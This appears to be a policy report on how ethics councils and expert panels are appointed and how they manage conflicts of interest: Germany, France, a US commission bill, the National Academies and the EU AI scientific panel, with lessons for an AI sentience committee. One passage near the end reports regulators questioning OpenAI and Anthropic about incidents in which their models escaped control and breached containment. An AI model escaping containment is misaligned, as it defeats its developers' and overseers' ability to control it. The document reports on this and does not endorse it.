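A court could enforce a charter that lists the kinds of expertise the committee needs, but the charter would have to allow for how new the field is. Murphy doubted that two recent papers made Levi an expert on vaccines, which have been studied for decades. Two recent papers on AI sentience might be a respectable record, and a charter that required many papers could limit the committee to the few people who started early.

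## Ethics councils and academies: appointment by parliaments and by scientists

Instead of one minister choosing a government's advisers, parliament can nominate them, several authorities can each appoint some of the members, or a scientific academy can assemble the committee. Germany, France and the United States use these methods for advice on medicine and biotechnology. In July 2026 two US senators proposed that Congress and the President jointly appoint a commission on AI and other technologies. All these methods reduce a minister's power over appointments, but they pass much of it to party leaders or established scientists.

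### Party shares on the German Ethics Council

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) advises the federal government and parliament on ethical questions, mostly in medicine and the life sciences. In 2019 its subjects included heritable gene editing, compulsory vaccination, robots in nursing care and the welfare of farm animals, according to its *Jahresbericht 2019* (2020).

The council has 26 members by law. The president of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, appoints half of them on the Bundestag's proposal and half on the government's (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024). They serve for four years and can serve a second term. They may not belong to a federal or state government or legislature while on the council, but a party can still nominate one of its loyal members who holds no such office.

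Party groups in the Bundestag nominate parliament's half of the German Ethics Council. In June 2024 the three governing parties submitted a joint list, which Deutscher Bundestag's *Wahl der vom Deutschen Bundestag zu benennenden Mitglieder des Deutschen Ethikrats* (2024) breaks down by party. The conservative CDU/CSU, then in opposition, submitted its own list (Deutscher Bundestag).

| Source of the nomination | New or reappointed members, 2024 |
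|---|---|
| SPD (governing) | 3 |
| Greens (governing) | 2 |
| FDP (governing) | 2 |
| CDU/CSU (opposition) | 4 |
| AfD (opposition) | 0, after the Bundestag rejected its nominee |
| Federal government | 10 |

The governing parties therefore chose 17 of these 21 people, either in the Bundestag or through the government. Four other members were still serving terms that had begun earlier.

A coalition gets this advantage because it nominates members through both parliament and the government. If it holds 55% of the Bundestag, it can expect about 7 of parliament's 13 nominations. With all 13 of the government's, it fills 20 of the 26 seats, or 77%. A larger coalition leaves fewer seats for the opposition. When the CDU/CSU and SPD governed together in 2008, they filled 23 seats on the first council and three opposition parties got one each, according to Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group that scrutinises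 genetic technology.

The law professor Oliver Lepsius, who advised the council on its conflict rules, called the under-representation of opposition parties glaring and concluded that the law itself places the council close to the government (*Befangenheitsregeln für die Ethikberatung*, 2019). He thought the council should therefore rely more on its members' personal reputations.

However, because members serve fixed terms, a council can soon outlast the government that chose most of them. The coalition behind the 2024 appointments collapsed about a week before the new council first met. By the following May, the CDU/CSU led the government, but it had chosen only four of the council's 21 latest appointees.

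### Rejected nominees and empty seats

The Bundestag votes on the parties' nominees, so a majority can reject one. On 6 June 2024 it rejected the far-right AfD's candidate, which left the council with 25 members instead of 26 (Deutscher Ethikrat). A majority may have good reasons to keep someone off an ethics council, but the same power would let it keep a scientist whose views it finds inconvenient off an AI sentience committee. A small party with only one nomination would then have no say in who sits on the committee.

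Bargaining can also leave a council with too few members to work. Vatican News (2024) reports that the German government spent months in 2024 failing to agree on its candidates. From April only the four members with unexpired terms remained in office, and the new council didn't meet until 14 November.

Single vacancies can last even longer. The Islamic scholar Muna Tatari left early, in March 2025, and the government's replacement, Rana Alsoufi, did not start until April 2026, according to Deutscher Ethikrat's *Rana Alsoufi in den Deutschen Ethikrat berufen*. Judith Simon, an expert on the ethics of information technology, left at the end of June 2026 (Deutscher Ethikrat). Five months later, Deutscher Ethikrat announced the appointment of Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher of machine ethics. A council of 26 can manage without one specialist for a while, but an AI sentience committee might have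 only one member who knows how to examine a model's internal workings.

The parties' choice of members has also drawn criticism. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Das Versagen des Deutschen Ethikrates* argues that an earlier council gave too much weight to church positions, though the foundation promotes secular humanism and so is not neutral in this dispute. The law expects the council to represent theological concerns, and the 2024 members included three Christian theologians as well as Tatari. Religious thinkers have an obvious place in a debate about how society should treat AI systems, but it is less clear that they should help decide whether a particular system meets Birch's test for a sentience candidate.

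### Looser conflict rules for a mixed council

Under the council's rules of procedure, as Lepsius described them in 2019, a member who thinks she may have a conflict of interest on a question must discuss it with the chair. If they agree that she has one, she stays out of the discussion and the decision. If they disagree, the other members decide in her absence whether she can take part.

Lepsius noticed that only the member concerned could raise a conflict of interest. A member who felt biased also needed the agreement of the chair or the council to withdraw. He recommended changing both rules.

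He did not want the council to become much stricter, though. He thought bodies that make binding decisions should have tighter conflict rules than bodies with a deliberately varied membership. Excluding someone from a mixed council removes the viewpoint she was there to provide, and may change which side has the majority. The council as a whole should be neutral, but each member only has to be open to argument.

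This is a good defence of members with strong opinions, but a weaker defence of members with money at stake, since a committee may be able to replace a sceptic who owns Google shares with one who doesn't.

Lepsius also proposed a new definition of bias, under which a member would be biased if a conflict of interest might keep her from expressing her own convictions. An employee who suspected that her company's chatbot could suffer, but feared losing her job if she said so, would count as biased. A scientist who had gradually adopted a company's outlook during ten years of its grants would not, because she would sincerely believe what she said. The drug committee studies couldn't separate these two kinds of influence.

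He trusted the other members to make the judgement, because they learn from working together who listens to arguments. That seems sensible for a council of theologians, lawyers and doctors who rarely depend on one another. But in AI sentience research, the colleagues judging a member might include her former student and someone who hopes to work for her employer.

The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung gives an example of a conflict of interest that came from legal work rather than from shares or a company job. Steffen Augsberg, a lawyer, argued for a ban on professional help with suicide while he was a member of the earlier council, and he also represented the government in court when it defended the ban. Representing the government committed him professionally to one side of the case, whatever his personal convictions.

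Members now declare their jobs and their posts on boards and advisory bodies on the council's website. According to the declaration form, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Abfrage Interessenerklärung*, the website will show "none" for any question a member leaves blank, so readers can't distinguish a member who has no ties from one who skipped the question. An AI sentience committee could avoid this by requiring members with no ties to write "none" themselves.

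### A US commission on human dignity

Senators Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) and Raphael Warnock (Democrat, Georgia) want to create a 17-member United States Commission on Human Dignity. The US Senate's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026) would have the commission advise Congress and the rest of the federal government on the ethics of AI, robotics, biotechnology and similar fields, but would give it no power to regulate.

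The bill divides the appointments between the President and Congress. If each person chooses someone sympathetic to his or her own party, the result looks like this:

| Appointed by | President's party | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| President | 5 | 0 |
| Senate majority leader, two on the minority leader's recommendation | 2 | 2 |
| Speaker of the House, two on the minority leader's recommendation | 2 | 2 |
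| Chairs and senior minority members of two congressional committees | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 6 |

Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, told States Newsroom that the commission could end up "fairly partisan" because one party controls every branch of government (*Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete*, 2026). But the imbalance comes from the President's five seats. The congressional seats split evenly whichever party has the majority, so the total would still be 11 to 6 if the other party won both houses of Congress.

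One president's appointees could also hold those five seats for almost the commission's entire existence. Members would serve for five years, and the commission would close on 1 October 2032. If the bill became law in early 2027 and the first members took their seats that summer, their terms would end a few months before the commission closed. A president elected in 2028 would fill a seat only if a member left.

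The 11 members could elect the chair and meet on their own, since a meeting needs only nine. The other six would have some protection, because the bill lets individual members add dissenting views to the annual report. It also allows removal only "for cause", so a new administration couldn't dismiss everyone as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee.

The bill has no rule against ties to industry. Members must have shown expertise and integrity in at least one listed field, and technology is on the list, so an AI company's chief scientist could qualify. The commission would write and publish its own conflict-of-interest policy, with procedures for disclosure, review and recusal, consistent with federal ethics law and the rules of both houses. Within those limits, members who owned shares in AI companies could help decide whether such holdings were grounds for recusal.

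Vardit Ravitsky, who runs the Hastings Center for Bioethics, supports the commission but wants AI developers to take part. She thinks its discussions would be very limited if nobody understood the technology. The bill would allow developers to take part but would not require it. It would also require the commission to hold public hearings with technologists, where developers could supply technical knowledge as witnesses, much as guest speakers do at the FDA.

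For questions about AI sentience, the commission's mandate may matter more than its membership. Its first duty would be to "defend the inherent dignity of the human person", whom the bill describes as embodied and endowed with a rational and moral nature. It would also have to watch federally supported research for threats to that dignity. The members could still investigate whether AI systems might be sentient, since the bill calls for continuing inquiry into AI. But however carefully the parties were balanced, the commission would have a legal duty to defend humans and no matching duty to consider anyone else, even if some members thought machine sentience plausible.

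The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on 23 July. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, which lists the measures it approved in August, does not include the bill, and there has been no sign of a vote since.

### France divides the choice among many authorities

In practice, several authorities choose the members of the French national ethics committee (CCNE). The President of the Republic chooses its chair and five people from the country's "main philosophical and spiritual families". Ministers propose others for their competence and interest in ethics, and research institutions and senior courts fill other places. Six representatives of associations have since joined the 39 ordinary members, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des représentants associatifs intègrent le Comité consultatif national d’éthique*. Some represent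 patients and contribute what the newspaper's interviewee calls lay expertise.

The CCNE's announcements show who proposed or chose many of its members, so people know whom to ask about an odd appointment and can challenge it more easily. CCNE (2024) records that a demographer was reappointed on the Prime Minister's proposal and a child psychiatrist on the research minister's. CCNE (2025) records that the President chose an essayist and a journalist for the spiritual families' seats.

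But several of these authorities belong to the same government, and a president and a prime minister from one party may want similar people. In September 2013, 22 of the committee's 40 members were new. The MP Virginie Duby-Muller pointed out that the committee was about to consider assisted reproduction and the end of life, and asked why religious leaders had lost their places (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 38863*). In another question to the government, an MP claimed that the President's choices had destroyed the committee's independence (Assemblée nationale). A third complaint was that people close to the left had joined, and that a president who wanted to consult his friends didn't need a permanent body (Assemblée nationale).

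The government answered by setting out the committee's legal composition. The law reserved five places for people who belonged to spiritual traditions but didn't require them to be clergy. The President could therefore remove religious leaders from the committee without breaking the rule. A law that reserved seats on an AI sentience committee for "consciousness science" could fail in the same way, because a minister might fill them all from one school of thought.

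Parliament has some say over the chair. When the government planned to reappoint the doctor Jean-François Delfraissy in 2021, a committee of the National Assembly questioned him in public before giving its opinion (Assemblée nationale). Under the French constitution, the committees of the two houses can block an appointment only if at least three-fifths of their combined votes cast are against it. They are therefore unlikely to block the candidate of a government with a secure majority, but a bad candidate still has to answer questions.

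Because so many people choose the members, nobody is responsible for the overall mix. France has addressed this for the balance between women and men. *Décret no 2022-436 du 28 mars 2022* (2022) sets out how the committee is to achieve equal representation. Under French Business Law's *Article R1412-1-5*, an authority with an even number of places to fill must choose as many women as men. The chair discusses the remaining places with the authorities, and if that fails, those with an odd number of places draw lots.

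The procedure for balancing women and men would be hard to use for opinions about AI, because some views, such as Anil Seth's, don't belong clearly to either side. A chair could still ask the authorities to coordinate on expertise, so that they don't all choose philosophers and end up with no one who can examine a neural network.

The 2022 decree also has half of the committee change at a time. About half changed in 2013, so the rule wouldn't prevent another large shift, but it makes the date predictable and stops a president from replacing everyone at once.

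### How the US National Academies build a committee

The US National Academies are private, non-profit bodies of scientists, engineers and doctors, whose existing members elect new ones. Government agencies pay for many of their studies. For each study the Academies set up a temporary committee, whose members don't have to belong to an academy and usually work unpaid. The process has four main steps:

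1. Staff work out what expertise the study needs and ask for suggestions inside and outside the Academies.
2. They draw up a slate of candidates for the Academies' leaders to approve.
3. They publish the candidates' names and short biographies, and the public normally has 20 days to comment.
4. The members discuss their possible biases and conflicts at the first meeting, and their appointments stay provisional until the Academies have considered the results and the public comments.

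A 1997 amendment to the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires much of this if a federal agency wants to use the advice. The agency can pay for the study but cannot manage or control the committee. The Academies must make their "best efforts" to appoint a balanced committee whose members have no relevant conflicts. They may appoint someone with a conflict if they decide that it is "unavoidable" and promptly disclose it to the public. In practice, this means the study needs particular expertise and the Academies can't find a suitable person without the conflict.

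The Academies decide whether they have looked hard enough, so in a small field this test has the same weakness as the FDA's waivers. But the public comment period lets outsiders suggest someone the Academies missed, or point out links that a biography left out, such as a candidate's role in a non-profit that had assessed a developer's model. A developer could use the same period to attack a critic, so staff would have to check the facts in a comment and ignore how many people had sent it.

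### Six members of the crops committee

The Academies had to defend their system after a study of genetically engineered crops. They formed the committee in 2014 to review decades of experience with the technology. According to Food Tank, the committee concluded in its report, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), that the crops did not threaten human health but had not discernibly increased yields.

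Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, examined the financial ties of the 20 people who wrote the report. They found that six had at least one financial conflict that should have been reported, and that the report disclosed none of these conflicts. Some had received research funding from companies with an interest in the crops, and others had relevant patents or patent applications. They also identified institutional conflicts at the Academies.

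Krimsky and Schwab chose the criteria themselves, and Schwab worked for an advocacy group. A reader who thought a patent application too minor to report would count fewer than six members with ties. Krimsky and Schwab also didn't show that any of the six had changed the committee's conclusions, and the finding about yields did little to promote the industry. Still, readers of a report on a disputed technology would want to know that nearly a third of its writers had such ties, even if they decided the ties didn't matter.

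The Academies replied on 1 March 2017 with a statement calling the committee's work perhaps the most comprehensive analysis of the subject so far (National Academies, 2017). The committee had reviewed about 1,000 publications and held three public meetings and 15 webinars. To address worries about biased sources, it had also recorded who funded hundreds of the studies it cited. This thoroughness counters the charge that the committee was careless, but it makes the missing disclosures look stranger, because readers could find out who had funded the cited research but not who had paid the people assessing it.

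The Academies also defended their "tested and trusted" conflict policies. A month later they had decided to start noting members' potential financial conflicts in published reports and were planning a wider review of the policy, according to a news article that the campaign site GMWatch reposted. James Hinchman, a senior official, said the idea had been gaining "more and more traction" for a couple of years, so the criticism may have sped up a change that was already under way.

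Krimsky and Schwab recall a similar case in psychiatry, where an earlier study exposed undisclosed conflicts of interest on the panels behind the fourth edition of the main American manual of mental disorders. The next edition listed its panel members' disclosures. In both cases the organisation became more open only after outsiders had checked for conflicts. An AI sentience committee could publish its members' interests in its first report, so that outsiders wouldn't have to uncover them.

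### Parties, disciplines and sponsors

| Body | Party bargaining | Selection by scientists | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Council | Strong in both halves | Weak | The federal budget |
| Proposed US commission | Strong, with an advantage for the President's party | Weak | Congress, with up to $2 million a year authorised |
| French ethics committee | Present, mainly through the President and ministers | Some, through research institutions | The state |
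| US National Academies | Weak | Strong | A different sponsor for each study, often a federal agency |

Party bargaining may make a report harder for politicians to dismiss, because people they chose have signed it. It suits Birch's second task, judging which precautions society should take, better than his first. Party leaders know little about consciousness science and would have to ask somebody for names. Developers' lobbyists already talk to them and could easily supply some. Few parties have a settled position on AI sentience yet, which might leave room for nominations on merit, but that could change quickly if a finding threatened jobs or investment.

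Scientists can judge work in their own field better than parliaments can, but an academy would first have to decide which field AI sentience belongs to. Neuroscientists might look for people who study brains and computer scientists for people who build models, and both might overlook philosophers who had spent years on the question. An academy's senior members also built their reputations before the subject existed, and may not know its younger researchers.

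Scientists as a group also have an interest in what a committee recommends, even if they own no shares in AI companies. Metzinger's proposed moratorium and Birch's licences could restrict university laboratories as well as companies, so computer scientists who chose the committee's members would be choosing people who might recommend restrictions on their own field.

The Academies' dependence on sponsors is less visible than a party's nomination. A sponsor can't pick the committee, but it usually helps decide the question the committee studies and can commission its next study from another body. A technology ministry could pay for a report on how to stop users from believing in AI sentience without asking whether those users might be right. Donations from developers to the academy would create a further conflict of interest, even if every committee member was independent.

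Parliamentary bodies also depend on their budgets. The Cruz and Warnock bill would only authorise $2 million a year, and Congress would still have to provide the money annually. But the German council can choose its own subjects, as could the proposed US commission, and members of both would stay in office between reports. An Academies committee normally disbands when it has finished its study. A second report on AI sentience would need a sponsor, and developers might replace every model covered in the first report before one was found.

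## The EU's AI scientific panel: developer employees excluded

The European Union has a standing panel of scientists who advise on AI, and nobody who works for an AI developer may sit on it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose the first 60 members in June 2026, whereas governments jointly appoint the UN's AI panel. Sentience is not among the panel's listed tasks, but a government that wanted to keep developers' staff off a sentience committee would probably look at the EU panel's rules first.

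### How the Commission chooses members

The panel's legal basis is Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires members to be impartial and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. It also requires the AI Office to have procedures to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest".

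The Act left most of the details to the Commission. They are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Selection | The Commission holds an open call and chooses from the applicants |
| Size | No more than 60; the Commission sets the number for each term after consulting the European AI Board |
| Nationality | One to three people from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the expertise it needs; together they fill at least four-fifths of the seats |
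| Gender | Balance as far as possible, with preference for the under-represented gender between equally qualified candidates |
| Term | Two years, with no limit on renewals |
| Chair | The panel recommends one of its members by majority vote, and the Commission makes the appointment |
| Ties to developers | No job or contract with an AI provider during the term "which could affect" a member's independence |
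| Publication | Members' names, CVs and declarations of interests go online |
| Dismissal | The Commission may dismiss a member who no longer meets the conditions on independence or confidentiality |

These rules do more to separate the panel from developers than from the Commission. Commission staff run the secretariat, which checks for conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so any work they start themselves is unpaid. All 60 terms end together, so the Commission could replace the whole panel in 2028 without dismissing anyone.

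Members have some protection in the meantime. The Regulation gives the Commission only a few grounds for dismissal, and members can prepare a warning about a dangerous model on their own initiative. However, the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) adds a vaguer ground, under which the Commission may dismiss members who can no longer contribute effectively.

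### What counts as a tie to a developer

"Provider" is the AI Act's term for those who supply AI, and the bar covers providers of any AI system, not only the makers of large models. A contract with a small firm that sells AI software to hospitals could therefore count, as could one with OpenAI.

Without the words "which could affect", the rule would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, because a subscription is a contract with OpenAI. The words let the AI Office ignore trivial contracts, but they could also let it decide that a valuable contract does not affect a particular member.

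The call for applications is stricter. It leaves out those words and applies the bar from the day a candidate applies, not just during the term. The Regulation lets the Commission set selection criteria in the call, so the Commission could reject a candidate because of a contract that the Regulation might have allowed.

Candidates also fill in a form declaring any jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, advisory boards and research support from the past five years, as well as current investments, patents and the interests of close family. They must also say whether they have held a position in which they "defended an opinion" in the field. Someone who had campaigned for AI welfare on behalf of a non-profit would probably have to say yes.

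A "yes" on the form doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Unlike the EU's narrow ban, which applies to everyone, this much wider review relies on Commission officials to judge whether the interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions, such as keeping her out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

### Four borderline candidates

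The bar doesn't usually exclude a professor whose laboratory has a grant from a developer, because the contract is usually with her university, and she is neither the developer's employee nor a party to the contract. She must declare the grant, along with any support that developers have given to the "research entity" she belongs to. The call doesn't define that phrase, which could mean her laboratory or the whole university. It also sets no limit on the size of a grant, and the form has no box for the amount. The AI Office therefore has to judge whether a grant that pays for three of her doctoral students, for example, could compromise her advice.

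Shareholders can serve too, because owning ordinary shares is not a job or, usually, a contract with the company. A candidate must declare current investments of more than €10,000 in a single company, or any that give her at least 5% of its votes. If she had €9,000 in each of five developers, she could answer "no" to the question about investments despite having €45,000 in the industry. The Regulation separately requires her to declare anything that people might reasonably think compromises her. The form ends with a question about other relevant interests, but she would have to judge for herself whether to mention the shares there.

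Neither document sets a cooling-off period, so a researcher could apply a month after leaving a developer, though she would have to declare the job. A researcher who applied while still working out her notice would be ineligible under the call, even if she left long before the panel first met.

Her old contracts are a harder problem because she may still have a confidentiality agreement with the company or an agreement about shares she has not yet received. Either could count as a "contractual relationship", and the AI Office would have to decide whether it could affect her independence. A confidentiality agreement plausibly could, because she might know something relevant about the company's models and be unable to share it with the panel. The rules also don't prohibit her from returning to the developer the day after her term ends, though the form requires members to report "upcoming activities"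 while they serve.

The bar is weakest for people whose employers sell services to developers. Suppose a researcher works for a non-profit that developers pay to test new models. Only the non-profit has a contract with the developer, so on a literal reading she can serve even if developers provide all of her employer's income. A freelance tester who did the same work for the same pay would contract directly with the developer and could be excluded.

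The researcher would have to name the non-profit on the form, but not its customers. The question about research support lists grants, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary help. Free access to an unreleased model would probably count as non-monetary help, but it isn't clear that a fee for testing would count as support. The Regulation requires the Commission to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks, so the AI Office could keep her away from work on her employer's customers, but only if it knew who they were.

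The bar on developer employees would exclude Kyle Fish while he works at Anthropic but not after he leaves. Jonathan Birch would have to declare his funding from Google Research and Microsoft Research, and officials would decide whether it mattered. Robert Long would be in a similar position to the non-profit tester if Anthropic paid his organisation, Eleos, for its assessment of Claude. An AI sentience committee could close this gap by asking candidates what share of their employer's income comes from developers.

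### The argument that conflicts can't be managed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, wanted a much stricter rule. In a September 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL thought the Commission could not "actively manage" conflicts in such an environment and should appoint only people who had none. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government, who wrote that a conflict of interest "must be eliminated".

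ICCL also argued that if the panel isn't objectively impartial, a company could have a court overturn a decision based on its advice, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March. This is a good reason for even a cautious government to want strict rules. If a sentience committee named a developer's chatbot as a sentience candidate, the developer would look for any weakness in the process, and a member with money from a rival developer would be an obvious one.

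The letter is less convincing on whether enough experts without conflicts exist. ICCL cited a US official's remark that truly neutral academic experts are "increasingly rare", but assured the Commission that it would have little trouble finding them because the EU and its member states fund the best academics. Both claims could be true if Europe has at least 60 such experts, but ICCL gave no figures. Public funding also doesn't prevent a laboratory from taking a company's money. ICCL suggested that if the Commission did run short, it could put experts with conflicts on a separate advisory forum instead.

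The Commission's draft came close to what ICCL wanted. According to ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider and listed "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria. ICCL asked the Commission to state explicitly that candidates who declared a conflict would be ineligible. It also noted that the draft required officials to consider members' possible conflicts when assigning work, which would be unnecessary if no member had any.

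The Commission resolved that inconsistency by relaxing the ban. The final text replaced the rule against financial interests with the one on jobs and contracts, and kept the instruction about possible conflicts. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) listed conflicts of interest among the subjects on which the text had changed significantly. The professor and the shareholder would probably have been ineligible under the draft, or would at least have had to argue that they qualified.

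The final exclusion also applies to only one side of many disputes about AI. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) notes that the exclusion doesn't expressly treat work for copyright owners or think tanks as compromising. It therefore might not apply to an employee of a publisher suing an AI company, or to someone at an investment fund that owns part of a developer, although officials could still find a conflict in either person's declaration.

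### Disclosure and industry experience

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, concentrated on disclosure. Its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) proposed fixed deadlines for publishing declarations and records of hearings, so that outsiders could check members' independence. It also proposed publicly identifying the members drafting each opinion, which would let readers compare the opinion with those members' interests without searching through 60 declarations.

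The two groups got some of what they wanted.

| Proposal | Made by | Final Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A declared conflict makes a candidate ineligible | ICCL | Not adopted |
| The AI Office must meet a deadline when it handles the panel's requests | ICCL | Adopted: two weeks after a complete request |
| The AI Office publishes its decisions on those requests, with reasons | ICCL | Not adopted; it gives the panel reasons for a refusal and reports its decisions to the AI Board |
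| Declarations go online within two weeks | Future of Life Institute | Partly adopted: "without undue delay" |
| The public can see who is drafting each opinion | Future of Life Institute | Not adopted |
| The panel publishes its alerts without naming the model or company | Future of Life Institute | Alerts are not on the list of documents to publish |
| A simple majority can issue an alert | Future of Life Institute | Adopted |
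| The panel consults industry, civil society and academics on every opinion | Future of Life Institute | Hearings are optional |

An alert is a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The voting rule change matters for conflicts of interest because a higher threshold would have let a smaller group of members block an alert. With 60 members, 31 votes are now enough to issue one.

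In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), who advises a conservative member of the European Parliament, argued for admitting people with industry experience. He said the best AI researchers often have research grants from companies or contracts to test their models. He thought this need not be a problem if a decent number of members had no such ties and the panel was "impartial as a group". He particularly wanted independent evaluators with first-hand knowledge of what the leading companies' models could do.

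The Regulation was already in force when Zenner wrote this, and it fits his view only partly. It allows a professor with a grant to serve, but someone with a personal contract to test models may have to give up the contract. It also has no test of impartiality for the panel as a whole. The Commission must balance members' countries and try to balance their genders, but it doesn't have to balance their views on AI or limit how many have taken developers' money, so every member could come from a laboratory with a developer's grant if officials found each grant acceptable on its own.

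Zenner's approach would work best if members had opposing biases, which they might not have on AI sentience. ICCL's approach avoids that risk but needs plenty of candidates. Zenner reports that hundreds of people applied for the EU panel's 60 places, but a sentience committee could expect far fewer applicants.

### The members appointed in June 2026

The European Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. According to the Commission, most members work at universities, and the others are in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

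Several institutions have more than one member on the panel. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its affiliates. The University of Cambridge names three panel members from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including the chair, and two more who used to belong to the centre. Five of the 60 members have worked at the same centre, even though the panel draws on a much larger field than AI sentience.

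The list includes at least one person from every EU country and one each from Iceland and Norway, but nobody from Liechtenstein. Another 11 members come from other countries, out of a maximum of 12. Zenner had doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced AI. Both have a member, but the list leaves out the people the Commission turned down, so we can't tell from it whether the quotas kept out stronger candidates.

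The quotas depend on members' nationality, not where they work. Three researchers whom the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced as members are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese, so they take up places for non-Europeans although the institute is in Germany. Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that announced his appointment (CAIS 2026), but he counts as European because he is Lithuanian. The EU needs its member states to trust the panel. A small country would gain little by copying these quotas for a sentience committee, since members' nationality has no bearing on whether an AI system can suffer.

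One panel member also has a post in the AI Office, which the panel advises. In July 2026 the Commission said that the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In November he was still on the list of panel members. The bar on developer employees doesn't cover this, because the AI Office is not an AI provider. The arrangement may help the two bodies work together, but Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and this independence is harder to guarantee when a member also advises the office's staff.

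### Counting ties to developers

The Commission publishes the members' declarations with their biographies, but its page does not include the number of members with ties to developers. That number would depend heavily on what counts as a tie.

| Members to count | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Those with a current job or contract with a developer | Nobody, or only people whose contracts officials judged harmless |
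| Those who worked for or advised a developer in the past five years | Former staff and consultants |
| Those with developer funding for their own research, or with shares above the form's threshold | Some academics and investors |
| Those whose university or institute received any developer funding | Possibly most of the academics |
| Those whose employer sells services to developers | Impossible to count from the form alone |

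A fair count would combine the second and third rows, counting each member once, and report the fourth row separately. It would include only companies that make general-purpose models, because the panel mainly advises on those. A critic could make the panel look captured by adding the fourth row to the total, and an official could make it look free of conflicts by counting only the first. A sentience committee could avoid this argument by publishing the figures itself and stating how it counted them.

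### Where developers can speak

Developers' staff can't sit on the panel, but it can still draw on their knowledge. The chair can ask for a hearing with outside witnesses if at least three members want one, and the secretariat must publish who took part and the hearing's conclusions. This is similar to the FDA's use of guest speakers, but the EU panel has no equivalent of the non-voting industry seat on many American drug committees.

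The panel can also get information that a company would not volunteer at a hearing. If a third of the panel agrees, the member leading a task can request that the Commission require documents from a developer. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Only the members working on the task see what the company sends. ICCL had wanted to remove the references to trade secrets because members already have a duty of secrecy.

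The panel has already helped with requests of this kind, contributing questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 about recent incidents in which their models had escaped control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to answer questions about every containment breach, whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since. A panel member employed by either company might have known some of the answers but could not have questioned her own employer so freely.

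For a sentience committee, this power to demand information could matter more than giving developers a seat, because an employee might not have seen her company's evidence or might not be free to share it. A government that excludes developers' employees without giving the committee this power would lose their knowledge without gaining access to the companies' evidence.

Industry is also represented on a separate body, the Advisory Forum. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants in business, universities and civil society. They serve for two years and advise on many aspects of the AI Act, including technical standards. Five organisations also have permanent seats, including the EU's rights agency, FRA (2026), and its cybersecurity agency.

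Article 67 of the AI Act, as reprinted on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small companies against larger ones. Campaigners doubt that the Forum does this. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total. ECNL promotes the interests of such groups. Its figure doesn't show whether the Forum is balanced, because some of the other 138 members are academics, who may also count as non-commercial.

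The Forum elected two chairs in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and the chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-powered analytics, represents commercial ones. The Starkdata executive's job would probably disqualify her from the scientific panel, but it is part of the reason she is on the Forum.

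The EU has therefore separated people who represent an interest from those who are supposed to be independent, much as Birch's scheme does. But the Forum is a poor substitute for his citizens' panel, because the Commission chooses experts and stakeholders as its members instead of drawing a random sample of the public.

### Whether the panel could consider AI sentience

AI sentience is not clearly within the panel's remit. The panel warns of serious risks from general-purpose models, helps develop ways to test what they can do, advises on how to classify them and supports the national authorities that enforce the AI Act. The call for applications lists risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. These are mainly harms to people, and the list doesn't include harm to an AI system.

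The panel could more easily study what happens when people believe that a chatbot is conscious. A company might exploit that belief to keep lonely users paying. This could count as harmful manipulation, which is one of the panel's first areas of work. The Advisory Forum has already discussed AI companions. But the panel could examine this risk thoroughly without asking whether the chatbot is conscious.

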